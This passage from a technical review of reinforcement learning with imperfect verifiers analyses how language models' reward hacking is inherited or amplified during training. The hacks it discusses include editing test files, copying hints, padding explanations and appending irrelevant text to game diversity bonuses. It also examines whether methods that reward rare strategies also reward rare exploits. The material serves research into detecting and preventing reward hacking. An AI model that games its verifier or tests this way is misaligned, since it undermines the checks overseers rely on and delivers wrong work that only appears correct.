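FlowRL and GFlowRL both beat GRPO on single-answer mathematics and on code. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.5% with GRPO, 35.6% with FlowRL and 40.9% with GFlowRL. Li and colleagues report smaller gains, including about 2% in mathematics.

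None of these papers measured how many rewarded responses were exploits. HypoSpace has a finite list of valid answers, so its verifier is hard to exploit. The code benchmarks use tests that could accept wrong programs, but the papers report only the scores. GFlowRL's experiments on attacking other models' safety training come closer, because AI classifiers judge whether an attack succeeded, but GFlowRL reports success only as measured by those classifiers.

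GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with one reward model and evaluated it with another, which might not reward the same exploits. MARA scored 1.45 on the second reward model, or 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. This suggests that MARA's extra diversity did not come mainly from exploiting the first reward model, though the two reward models could share weaknesses.

Moya and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepts exploits, but they trained only for acceptance. When exploits initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout the run. When they made up 50%, correctness fell throughout, even as acceptance rose. Under inheritance, exploits' share of accepted responses would have stayed the same in each run, so correctness could have risen in both.

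## Why training in practice moves away from those shares

The KL-penalised optimum keeps equally rewarded modes in their original proportions, but real training takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the average reward, and often with no KL penalty. Neither Zhang nor Moya and colleagues used one when training their language models. The prompts also share one set of parameters, so a step that improves the answer to one problem changes the answers to others. Modes can therefore gain or lose share even when every accepted response earns a reward of exactly 1.

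### The most common mode pulls ahead

Take a single prompt first, and suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each mode. The policy learns only from responses it produces, so a mode it produces often gets more reinforcement than a rare one. *Wrong the Same Way* gives the rate for any two accepted modes with probabilities π₁ and π₂, up to a constant factor:

d/dt ln(π₁ ÷ π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p),

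where p is the probability of acceptance. The more common mode always gains on the other, and the gap stops widening only when everything passes.

In the median-finding task, with all failures treated as one further mode, this rule changes the shares of accepted responses as follows:

| Responses accepted | Mode A | Mode B | Mode E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
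| 99% | 94% | 5% | 1% |

The exploit nearly disappears, but the unusual correct algorithm also loses most of its share. If the exploit had started with a 60% share, it would have finished with 94%.

### The growth condition

A neural network doesn't have a separate score for each mode. Correct programs and exploits share features, so raising the probability of one can raise or lower the other. Moya and colleagues worked out when the exploit share grows in this more general case, assuming that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability in very small steps.

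Let q be the exploit share and z = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), which rises exactly when q does. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the log of the group's probability. This is a vector pointing in the direction in which changing the parameters makes the group more likely fastest. With s_C for correct responses, s_E for exploits and s_R for rejected responses,

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q |s_E − s_C|²].

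The exploit share grows whenever the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets hack bias. It is never negative, and it is proportional to the exploit share. Training reinforces whatever passes, so each step favours exploits more strongly when they make up more of the passing responses. The bias can therefore increase the exploit share, which in turn increases the bias.

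The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. The vector s_C − s_R is the change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones. If this change also makes exploits more likely relative to correct responses, the leakage is positive and adds to the bias. If it makes exploits less likely relative to correct responses, the leakage is negative and can outweigh the bias.

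The average gradient for accepted responses is (1 − q)s_C + q s_E, so the expression in brackets is the dot product of s_E − s_C with that average minus s_R. The exploit share therefore grows when the gradients of accepted responses lie, on average, further in the direction of the exploits than those of rejected responses.

Moya and colleagues' simulation makes this easy to picture. It has eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 exploits and 16 rejected responses, and the policy scores every response on four features. On the feature that separates the groups, correct responses average −1 and exploits average +1. The researchers held the initial exploit share at 30% and moved only the rejected responses:

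| Rejected responses average | Leakage at start | Hack bias at start | Sum | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose for longer, then fell |
| +0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

At a 30% exploit share, accepted responses average −0.4. This is slightly closer to the exploits than rejected responses at −0.5, so the share grows slowly at first and then faster as the bias builds. When the rejected responses are at +0.5, moving away from them also means moving away from the exploits.

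This also explains why correctness rose throughout the earlier runs when exploits started at 10% of accepted responses and fell throughout when they started at 50%. In those runs, rejected responses averaged −0.5, so the exploit share grew only if it started above 25%. That threshold is specific to this simulation. In the first row of the table, even a tiny exploit share would grow, while in the last row the share would have to start above 75% to grow. So neither the starting share nor the verifier's error rate determines on its own whether an exploit will spread.

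### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing exploit share doesn't always make the model worse. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), so it can rise if acceptance rises fast enough. Moya and colleagues proved that training passes through a stretch where reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as exploits make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the exploit share rises from 30% to 45%, correct responses fall from 42% to 38.5% even though the reward rises by ten points.

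Moya and colleagues also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error before them, so copying the hint was an exploit. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

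Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, as did five more from a different starting mixture, which ended with 0.5% of answers correct. These are large changes for only 320 sampled responses per run. But the exploit, copying hints, already produced most of the accepted answers at the start (56% and 61% for the two mixtures), so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an exploit that began at 10%.

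### One shared mistake or 64 separate ones

Copying the hint also worked on every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* tests how much this matters, in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

The task is to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts. An answer can be any of the 100 two-digit strings. The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 102,000 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the right product and exactly one wrong string, so its false-positive rate is always 1 in 99. The researchers varied only how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong string, from a different one for each of the 64 prompts to a single one for all of them.

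Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the transformer to answer some prompts well and others badly, and to put a small probability on the accepted mistakes. It started reinforcement learning with 44.1% of answers correct and an exploit share of 12.8%, averaged over prompts. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the researchers did ten runs for each condition.

When every prompt had its own accepted mistake, the exploit share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 prompts shared the same accepted mistake, the exploit share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of prompts sharing a mistake and the number of mistakes accepted per prompt, each over an eightfold range. The number of prompts sharing a mistake accounted for 43% of the variation in how far the odds of an exploit moved, and the number of mistakes per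 prompt accounted for 12%.

### How prompts affect each other's answers

Suppose the verifier accepts the wrong answer 17 on some prompts and rejects it on the rest. Training compares each reward with the prompt's average reward, p. When 17 is accepted, it earns 1 − p more than average and the update makes it more likely, but when it is rejected, it earns p less than average and becomes less likely. These updates change the same parameters, so each one also affects how likely 17 is on the other prompts.

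If the model is equally likely to answer 17 on every prompt, and a fraction u of prompts accept it, the updates add up to something proportional to

u(1 − p) − (1 − u)p = u − p.

In this simplified case, a wrong answer spreads only if the fraction of prompts on which it passes exceeds the pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread at first and decline later, unless it passes on every prompt.

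The model's initial probabilities also matter. In the main experiment, the transformer was about six times as likely to give a mistake on prompts where the verifier accepted it as on other prompts. When the verifier accepted the same mistake on 16 of the 64 prompts, those prompts therefore held 68% of the model's probability on that mistake. The pass rate should be compared with this 68%, rather than with the 25% of prompts that accepted the mistake. The researchers also trained a version that gave the shared mistake almost equally often on every prompt. Sharing parameters then made the mistake less likely, even when half the prompts accepted it. The only exception was the condition where all of them did.

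The rule indicates a direction but isn't an accurate forecast. Its sign matched that of the other prompts' exact effect in 93% of the averages the researchers checked, but for only 70% of individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

There is better evidence that shared parameters are responsible. In one experiment, each of the 64 prompts had its own copy of the transformer, which started from the same weights as the others and trained on that prompt alone. The results no longer depended on how many prompts shared a mistake. When the same mistake was accepted on every prompt, the separate copies reduced the exploit share by 9 percentage points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

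### Learning rates and random seeds

The rise in the mean exploit share from 12.8% to 16.0% is, by itself, weak evidence of amplification. The ten runs ended with exploit shares of 2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%. Their median is 11%, below the starting level, and the mean would also be below it without the 56% run.

The change in exploit share depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The first four rows use exact gradients, and the last three use GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt.

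| Method | Learning rate | Each prompt has its own mistake | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| | 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| | 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |

The shared mistake does better than the separate ones in every row, but whether it grows at all depends on the learning rate. The headline figures use a cautious choice, the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. With exact gradients and a shared mistake, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both ended with a reward of 1.000 to three decimal places. The exploit share rose by 3 points at one rate and 60 at the other, a difference that could not be detected from the reward alone.

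### Are exploits inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about how RLVR affects a model's exploitation of a verifier's mistakes. Some think the trained model inherits its exploits from the starting model, and that training changes little except how often responses pass. Others think training amplifies the exploits.

Zhang provides the best evidence for inheritance. Zhang trained one copy of each model against the original, weak tests and another against a much larger set of extra tests, with everything else the same. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded what fraction of those that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This check predicted where undeserved rewards would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the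 others. The overall proportion of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat, even in a run twice as long.

The weak tests also didn't do much harm. On held-out tasks, the copy trained against them scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other. However, both copies improved by less than 3 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The shares may have stayed constant partly because training hadn't changed these small models much.

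*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also suggests that verifier errors are tolerable, but its evidence comes from random errors. With 5% of correct programs wrongly rejected, raising the rate of wrongly accepted ones from 5% to 50% lowered the peak test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. This is little evidence about exploits, because a verifier that errs at random may accept a wrong program once and reject it the next time, which leaves the model no consistent error to learn.

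In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers that made either random or consistent errors. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and still got most of the arithmetic right, but they stopped improving at a lower level than with an accurate verifier. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and correctness fell to nearly zero.

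Both words work on every prompt, so the number of prompts an exploit works on can't be the whole explanation. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, whereas the code replaced the working that led to correct answers. Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides only caused a plateau, despite the strictly higher error rate.

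In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features that explained why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. One flawed verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise extra ones. After 150 steps, the verifier's score had reached 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late response, the model listed eight features when three would have been enough. The rewards were graded, and padding could earn more than a precise but incomplete explanation, so even the KL-penalised optimum would have favoured padding.

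The same model barely changed under a verifier that checked only the final decision. Within a few steps, almost every response passed, so GRPO-style training had no differences in reward to learn from, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score fell only to 0.714. In Moya and colleagues' equation, this corresponds to the factor 1 − p approaching zero. A very lax verifier can therefore leave existing behaviour nearly intact because the model stops learning.

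Some apparent amplification is inheritance, because the exploit share across all accepted responses can rise even when the share on each prompt stays the same. Suppose an easy prompt passes 90% of the time and 1% of its accepted responses are exploits, while a hard prompt passes 10% of the time and 50% of its accepted responses are exploits. Exploits then make up 5.9% of all accepted responses. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing either prompt's exploit share, the overall share rises to 25.5%, because the hard prompt now contributes as many accepted responses as the easy one. *Wrong the Same Way* avoids this by calculating the exploit share for each prompt and then averaging across prompts.

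*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to isolate what training teaches by counting only the criteria for which a model newly gets credit. It then checks how many of these a panel of reference judges rejects. This is a sensible way to set aside the starting model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If training raises acceptance while the exploit share stays at 10%, then 10% of the newly accepted responses will be exploits.

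Falling correctness is clearer evidence that training has moved away from the shares inherited from the reference policy. At the KL-penalised optimum with a 0/1 reward, every accepted response is at least as likely as it was in the reference policy. So if the verifier accepts all correct answers and correctness still falls below its starting level, inheritance can't explain the result. By this test, training amplified hint copying in Moya and colleagues' experiment.

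The main results fit the idea that reach matters:

| Work | What the verifier wrongly accepted | Works on every prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Particular wrong programs | No | Exploit share roughly constant |
| Egashira and colleagues | Any response containing "python" | Yes | Correctness fell to nearly zero |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Edited tests or targets | Yes | Exploit rates above 96% in two models |
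| Moya and colleagues | Copied hints | Yes | Correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2% |

*Wrong the Same Way* proposes this explanation as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the relevant quantity in a full-sized language model. The paper's experiment is very small, with answers two symbols long and mistakes that the researchers planted. The experiment also doesn't quite reproduce Zhang's result, because mistakes confined to one prompt shrank sharply at moderate learning rates instead of keeping their share.

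Even so, inheritance and amplification seem to occur under different conditions. With equal rewards, inheritance is a good approximation when the KL penalty is strong or training makes little progress. Amplification is most likely when the model already produces an exploit fairly often, the exploit works on most prompts, and the training steps are large. A loophole that works on every prompt isn't enough, since most of the models in *Countdown-Code* did not use one until they had seen demonstrations of it.

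### Local solutions and general exploits

This puts B at a disadvantage in the median-finding task. Splitting the list around a chosen value is a good way to find a median but is useful in few other programming tasks, while editing the test file works on almost any task whose tests the model can access.

Suppose the model trains on many such tasks, and 90% of its attempts to use the splitting method are on tasks where the method passes. By the simplified rule, the combined push on the method is 0.9 − p, where p is the share of responses that pass. The push is positive at first, when p is 20%, but negative once p exceeds 90%. The push on test-editing is 1 − p, which shrinks but never becomes negative. Late in training, the model would therefore start to use the legitimate splitting method less while still increasing its use of test-editing.

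This is an extrapolation, because *Wrong the Same Way* measured the effect only for wrong answers. Correct answers to different multiplication prompts hardly affected one another, so other tasks might not reduce B's share much. But they wouldn't help maintain it either, and B would still lose share to A on its own task.

Shared parameters favour general methods, and a method's generality is only loosely related to its honesty. A correct method that works on many problems gets as much support from other prompts as a general exploit does, and a memorised answer to one test gets as little as B does.

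A KL penalty would preserve narrow exploits along with B. When each multiplication prompt had its own accepted mistake, raising β to 0.3 stopped the exploit share from falling, and accuracy ended at 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

Repairing the verifier works better if the repair targets exploits that work across prompts. The researchers planted two kinds of mistake in one model: a wrong string accepted on all 64 prompts, and a separate wrong string for each prompt. They fixed either the shared mistake or the 64 separate ones, and both repairs removed the same number of errors from the verifier. Fixing the shared mistake led to higher accuracy than fixing the separate ones, by 8 percentage points at the cautious learning rate and by 38 at three times that rate.

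## Methods that reward rare strategies

Ordinary training tends to crowd out unusual correct solutions such as B, so several research groups have proposed giving rare strategies extra credit. They developed these methods mainly on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The methods treat any solution that passes the verifier as correct, so a rare exploit that passes would earn extra credit too.

### Strategy collapse

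Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that a model that loses strategies eventually loses accuracy too. In their experiments, test accuracy often improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened with GRPO, two of its variants (DAPO and GSPO), and GRPO plus a divergence penalty.

They define a strategy by how responses affect each other during training. For each response, they take the gradient of its log-probability, the same kind of vector as in Moya and colleagues' growth condition. If the dot product of two gradients is positive, reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely. Two responses belong to the same strategy if their dot product is positive and they react in nearly the same way to training on any other response in the sample. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, correct solutions that used the same method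 were much more strongly linked in this way than those that used different methods.

Their main theorem says that after a short initial period, a single strategy will very probably hold almost all of the probability on a given prompt. It makes several assumptions:

- Training and test prompts come from the same distribution.
- The policy that generates responses updates at every step.
- Test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1.
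- The learning rate η is tiny, and the response length L is much smaller than 1/η, which is in turn much smaller than L³. A learning rate of one in a million with responses of 1,000 tokens would fit.

According to a second theorem, a model needs many usable strategies to be accurate on a varied test set. With N test prompts and at least m initial strategies per prompt, the required number grows in proportion to m × N^(accuracy − γ), where γ is an upper bound on how often a response to one prompt gives the answer to another. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes strategies until the model can no longer maintain its accuracy.

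The evidence that this concentration causes the drop in accuracy is indirect. Tracking strategies during training is impractical, so the paper instead measures how closely the gradients of sampled responses align. This index crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy fell, but an early warning sign need not be the cause. The paper also acknowledges an exception for GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Different questions share the same few answers, so the second theorem doesn't apply and concentration need not reduce accuracy.

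The main theorem also doesn't show which strategy will come to dominate. If the verifier accepts an exploit, training could concentrate on it as easily as on an honest method.

### Mesh Learning

To prevent collapse, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning. Before training, a separate language model, the coach, writes four short descriptions of different approaches to each problem. The descriptions contain no calculations or answers. The model being trained then generates a separate group of responses for each description.

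An extra term in the objective keeps the four strategies growing at similar rates. For each strategy, it takes the average log-probability of the accepted responses and subtracts the same average under the starting model. It converts the four differences into shares that add up to 1. The push on each strategy is proportional to ¼ minus its share. If the shares were 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the term would hold back the first strategy, leave the second alone and reinforce the other two.

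Mesh Learning had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Qwen3-4B scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. The advantage was larger with many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 32.6 percentage points more of the problems than the best baseline. Without the balancing term, the coach's descriptions brought little or no improvement, so better hints alone don't explain the gains.

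An exploit is unlikely to be one of the four strategies itself, because the coach would have to suggest it. This is an advantage over methods that discover strategies in the model's own output. But an exploit can still be counted as an example of a legitimate strategy. Suppose the coach suggests the splitting method for the median task, and the model can't implement it reliably but can edit the tests. Most of the accepted responses in that group would then be test edits. If the group lagged behind the others, the balancing term would reinforce those edits, even though it is meant to preserve the splitting method.

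### Dividing credit by cluster size

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, reward rare strategies among the responses the model already produces. Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, changes one step of GRPO:

1. The model answers a problem eight times, and the verifier scores each answer.
2. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
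3. A judge, which is a larger model from the same family, reads all eight answers and groups them by high-level approach. Its instructions tell it to ignore differences in sub-steps and implementation.
4. The method divides each advantage by f^α, where f is the number of answers in the same cluster and α is between 0 and 1.

With α at 0, this is ordinary GRPO. With α at 1, an answer in a cluster of five gets a fifth of its usual credit, while an answer in a cluster of its own keeps all of it. (Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling also divides by frequency, but it does so before GRPO compares the rewards.)

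Hu, Wang and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and averaged it over values of k up to 64. Rewarding rare strategies raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on AIME problems to 0.160, compared with 0.116 for ordinary GRPO. Gains were smaller in physics (0.228 to 0.236) and medicine (0.560 to 0.564).

They also checked whether the trained model used more of the methods that people use. On 20 AIME problems, they compared 32 answers per problem with a list of human solutions. The trained model covered more human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the original model found two. But the comparison didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding rarity.

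### A group of eight

Suppose that eight attempts at the median task include five that use A (sorting), one that uses B (splitting), one that uses E (editing the tests) and one failure. The average reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each accepted program has an advantage of 0.38, and the failure has −2.65. If the judge puts the failure in a cluster of its own, the accepted programs share the positive credit as follows:

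| α | Mode A | Mode B | Mode E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The exploit's share of the positive credit rises from 1/7 to 1/3, as B's does. Its advantage is still 0.38, but the advantage of each A program falls to 0.08. Because probabilities add up to 1, a smaller increase in A's probability leaves more for both B and E.

The result also depends on how the judge groups the programs. The next table keeps α at 1.

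| What the judge does | Mode A | Mode B | Mode E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the failure on its own | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Groups the failure with A | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| Groups the failure with B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Groups the failure with E | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Puts the failure on its own and groups E with A | 42% | 50% | 8% |

Failed attempts make a cluster larger and so reduce the credit for each success in it. This penalises unusual methods that are hard to carry out. If the model often fails when it tries such a method (B) but almost never fails when it edits the tests (E), failures reduce the credit for B and barely affect E.

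In the last row, an exploit gains only if the judge classifies it as a different approach. If the program contains an ordinary-looking sort and the judge misses the edited test file, the exploit gets less credit than under GRPO. A judge that detected the edit would give it four times as much.

Splitting the exploit into several clusters raises its total share of the positive credit. Another group has four A programs, one B program, two test edits and one failure. One edit makes the check always pass and the other changes the expected answer, like the two kinds of cheating in *Countdown-Code*. GRPO gives the two edits 29% of the positive credit. With α at 1, they get 33% if the judge puts them in one cluster and 50% if it puts them in two.

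Rarity weighting can also work against an exploit that is already common. In a group with six test edits, one honest program and one failure, GRPO gives the honest program 14% of the positive credit, while rarity weighting with α at 1 gives it 50%. Copied hints made up more than half of accepted answers at the start of Moya and colleagues' experiment, so rarity weighting might have helped there.

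But it can't help when a group contains no honest success. On the hardest train problems, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule in only about 3% of its attempts. If those successes were spread evenly, about 77% of groups of eight would contain none, and the lists of labels would get all the positive credit at any value of α.

### Keeping the total credit fixed

Uniqueness-Aware RL reduces the credit for common strategies without increasing it for rare ones. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, instead move credit from common strategies to rare ones. Their method, Cue-GRPO, clusters only the accepted answers, so failures don't affect the weights. It multiplies the advantage of each accepted answer by

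N f^(−α) ÷ Σ f^(−α),

where N is the number of accepted answers and the sum runs over all of them. These multipliers average 1, so the total positive credit doesn't change.

In the original group of eight, with α at 1, the exploit's multiplier is 7/3, which raises its advantage from 0.38 to 0.88. At α = 0.8, the value Cao and colleagues use, the multiplier is 2.07 and the exploit gets 30% of the credit.

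Two later adjustments change these figures. The method resets the multiplier to 1 for some one-member clusters that look like artefacts, which could affect either B or E. If necessary, it also adds a constant to every multiplier so that every accepted answer gets at least 1.05 times its usual credit. If the reset didn't apply, the exploit would end with 2.55 times its usual credit and a 25% share.

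Cue-GRPO clusters answers without a judge, by grouping those with similar combinations of 27 textual cues, such as a square-root sign or the phrase "Case 1". This adds about 6% to training time, compared with 62% for a judge. The cues are specific to mathematics, so a version for code would need new ones. Including file edits among them would help put tampering in its own cluster.

On AIME problems, Cue-GRPO raised average pass@k (for k up to 256) from 39.9% to 42.8% in the main run. Two repeats with different random seeds gained 1.9 and 0.6 points. Cao and colleagues' own version of Uniqueness-Aware RL scored 38.3%, below ordinary GRPO, but they used a smaller, compressed judge and a different training set-up.

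They also tried assigning answers to clusters at random. Average pass@k for k up to 128 was 32.6% with GRPO, 34.1% with random clusters and 36.2% with cues. Random clusters, which make no attempt to identify strategies, therefore produced about two-fifths of the improvement. The exact proportion is unreliable because these were single runs and results from Cue-GRPO varied by about 3 points between seeds. Still, better pass@k is weak evidence that a method has preserved particular strategies.

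### Remembering earlier solutions

The methods described so far measure rarity within one group of answers. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also compares each answer with earlier ones. For each prompt, it stores the embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) of the six most recent accepted answers. Only accepted answers earn a bonus, which is 1 minus the answer's cosine similarity to the closest embedding in the store or the current group.

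Hu, Jia and colleagues interpret each unit of bonus as the discovery of a correct mode that the store did not yet cover. If the verifier can be exploited, the bonus could equally reflect the discovery of a new exploit. The first edited test file would earn a large bonus, and copies would earn almost nothing while the first remained in the store. But six newer accepted answers are enough to push it out. A strategy the model hasn't used recently then counts as new again, which would help to keep the model using both B and E.

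ExTra's bonus also applies when every answer in a group passes, a case in which GRPO alone provides no learning signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, that lack of a signal limited the damage from the very lax verifier. With the bonus, training would instead reinforce the most unusual accepted answers, whether or not they were correct.

ExTra's second component restarts failed attempts at hard problems from a promising intermediate step. The full method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 52.0%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone produced most of the gain, raising the scores to 51.1% and 70.6%. Making the bonus five times larger reduced the full method's scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, worse than ordinary GRPO.

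*Rewarding the Rare* traces the idea of storing diverse successes to older quality-diversity algorithms, which keep an archive of solutions that perform well and behave differently from one another. In the usual design, a new solution competes only with those that behave similarly, so an exploit unlike any honest solution would stay in the archive no matter how many honest solutions the algorithm found. ExTra's small store eventually drops a strategy that the model stops using, whereas an archive can keep it indefinitely.

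### Gaming the diversity bonus

A diversity bonus can also create a new exploit, even if the verifier is accurate. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models with a bonus for groups of answers whose embeddings point in different directions. They calculated the bonus from the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the answers. The determinant measures the volume that the embeddings span and is close to zero when two answers are nearly identical.

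A model trained with both this bonus and a check of the final answer on school-level word problems learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly calculated that someone had 110 coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The answer was right, so the model earned the full reward for correctness, and the extra text made its responses more diverse.

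Chen and colleagues then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model adapted by adding text superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating how long Bobby spent on breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The exploit disappeared only when they replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response.

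The choice of diversity measure matters too. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with ordinary GRPO and asked to recommend a city chose Tokyo 97 times out of 100. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced mostly New Orleans and Asheville, because two distant clusters are enough to make the average large. Rewarding the determinant produced eleven cities. In a coding task, average distance could favour a policy that split its responses between one honest method and a distant exploit.

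Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, with this kind of gaming in mind. It gives a bonus for either wording that differs from that of the other responses in the group or formulas that no other response contains. DIVER caps the bonus, reduces its weight as training proceeds and gives it only to correct responses. When the researchers gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

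The paper also offers a proof that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, but the proof doesn't seem to apply to the bonus the paper uses. The total bonus for a complete response is essentially its diversity score, so two accepted responses with different diversity scores no longer earn the same reward. Even a small difference in reward can matter when the KL penalty is weak.

Huang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in Mesh Learning by comparing each strategy with the starting model. They had considered dividing each response's log-probability by its length, but realised that a model could then improve its score by adding predictable filler.

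### When the correctness check is what fails

All of these methods except Chen and colleagues' give extra credit only to responses that the verifier accepts or that score above average. Hu, Jia and colleagues argue that this prevents degenerate exploration, because an unusual failure earns no bonus. DIVER's results support that argument. The restriction is better than rewarding every unusual response.

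The restriction doesn't resolve the objection about exploits, because an exploit has already passed the check. In the group of eight, it removes the failure but treats B and E identically. It also wouldn't have prevented the irrelevant text in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because those responses contained correct answers.

Rewarding rarity may make an imperfect verifier less reliable in practice. In the group of eight, one of the seven accepted programs is an exploit, and it is one of only two that gain from their rarity. The risk from these methods therefore depends on the proportion of exploits among rare accepted responses, which can be much higher than the proportion among all accepted responses. A novelty bonus based on Miao and colleagues' representation would reward the distance that they penalised as a sign of hacking.

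This is less of a problem for ordinary bugs. A judge would probably group wrong programs like those in Zhang's experiment with the honest programs they resembled, which would give them no advantage over the honest ones. It is also less of a problem in competition mathematics, where answers are hard to guess. But on a four-option test, a bad argument leads to the right option by chance about a quarter of the time, and a judge could mistake it for a rare strategy.

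The closest experiment to a direct test comes from image generation. He, Ye and colleagues (*GARDO*, 2025) trained an image model on two rewards that it could exploit, one for rendering text accurately and one for following instructions about objects and their positions. For each above-average image, they multiplied the advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in the group. They also applied a KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranked much higher than two other reward models did.

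The table gives average scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that the researchers used only for evaluation.

| Training method | Text task | Object task |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| GRPO with no KL penalty | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity multiplier | 9.22 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 9.75 | 9.27 |

The diversity multiplier improved quality on both tasks, even though the training rewards were exploitable. One reason may be that the exploit was common. Training with ordinary GRPO made the images much more alike, so rewarding distance may have counted against the exploit, as it does in the group with six test edits. But He and colleagues always used the multiplier together with the selective KL penalty in these experiments, so the results don't establish what the multiplier would do without the penalty.

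None of these papers tests a rarity bonus on a language model whose verifier has a known exploit. *Countdown-Code* would be a suitable environment because it also measures the true reward. If a model began reinforcement learning there with the 1.2% exploit rate found in the demonstrations, about 9% of groups of eight would contain an exploit. Most of those groups would contain only one, which rarity weighting would favour. Once exploits became the majority, the same weighting would favour the remaining honest solutions. Rarity weighting might therefore make the exploit spread sooner but keep it below the 96% that two models reached with ordinary training. Researchers would need to track the exploit rate throughout the run, because the final rate alone could hide the faster early spread and make the method look purely protective.

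## Accepting any match or requiring every condition

The rarity bonuses described above depend on a single verifier, so an exploit that passes it also receives the bonus. An obvious remedy is to judge each response by several criteria, but its effect depends on how the scheme combines them. An "any" rule accepts a response that meets at least one criterion and uses its highest score. An "all" rule requires a response to meet every criterion and uses either its lowest score or the product of its scores.

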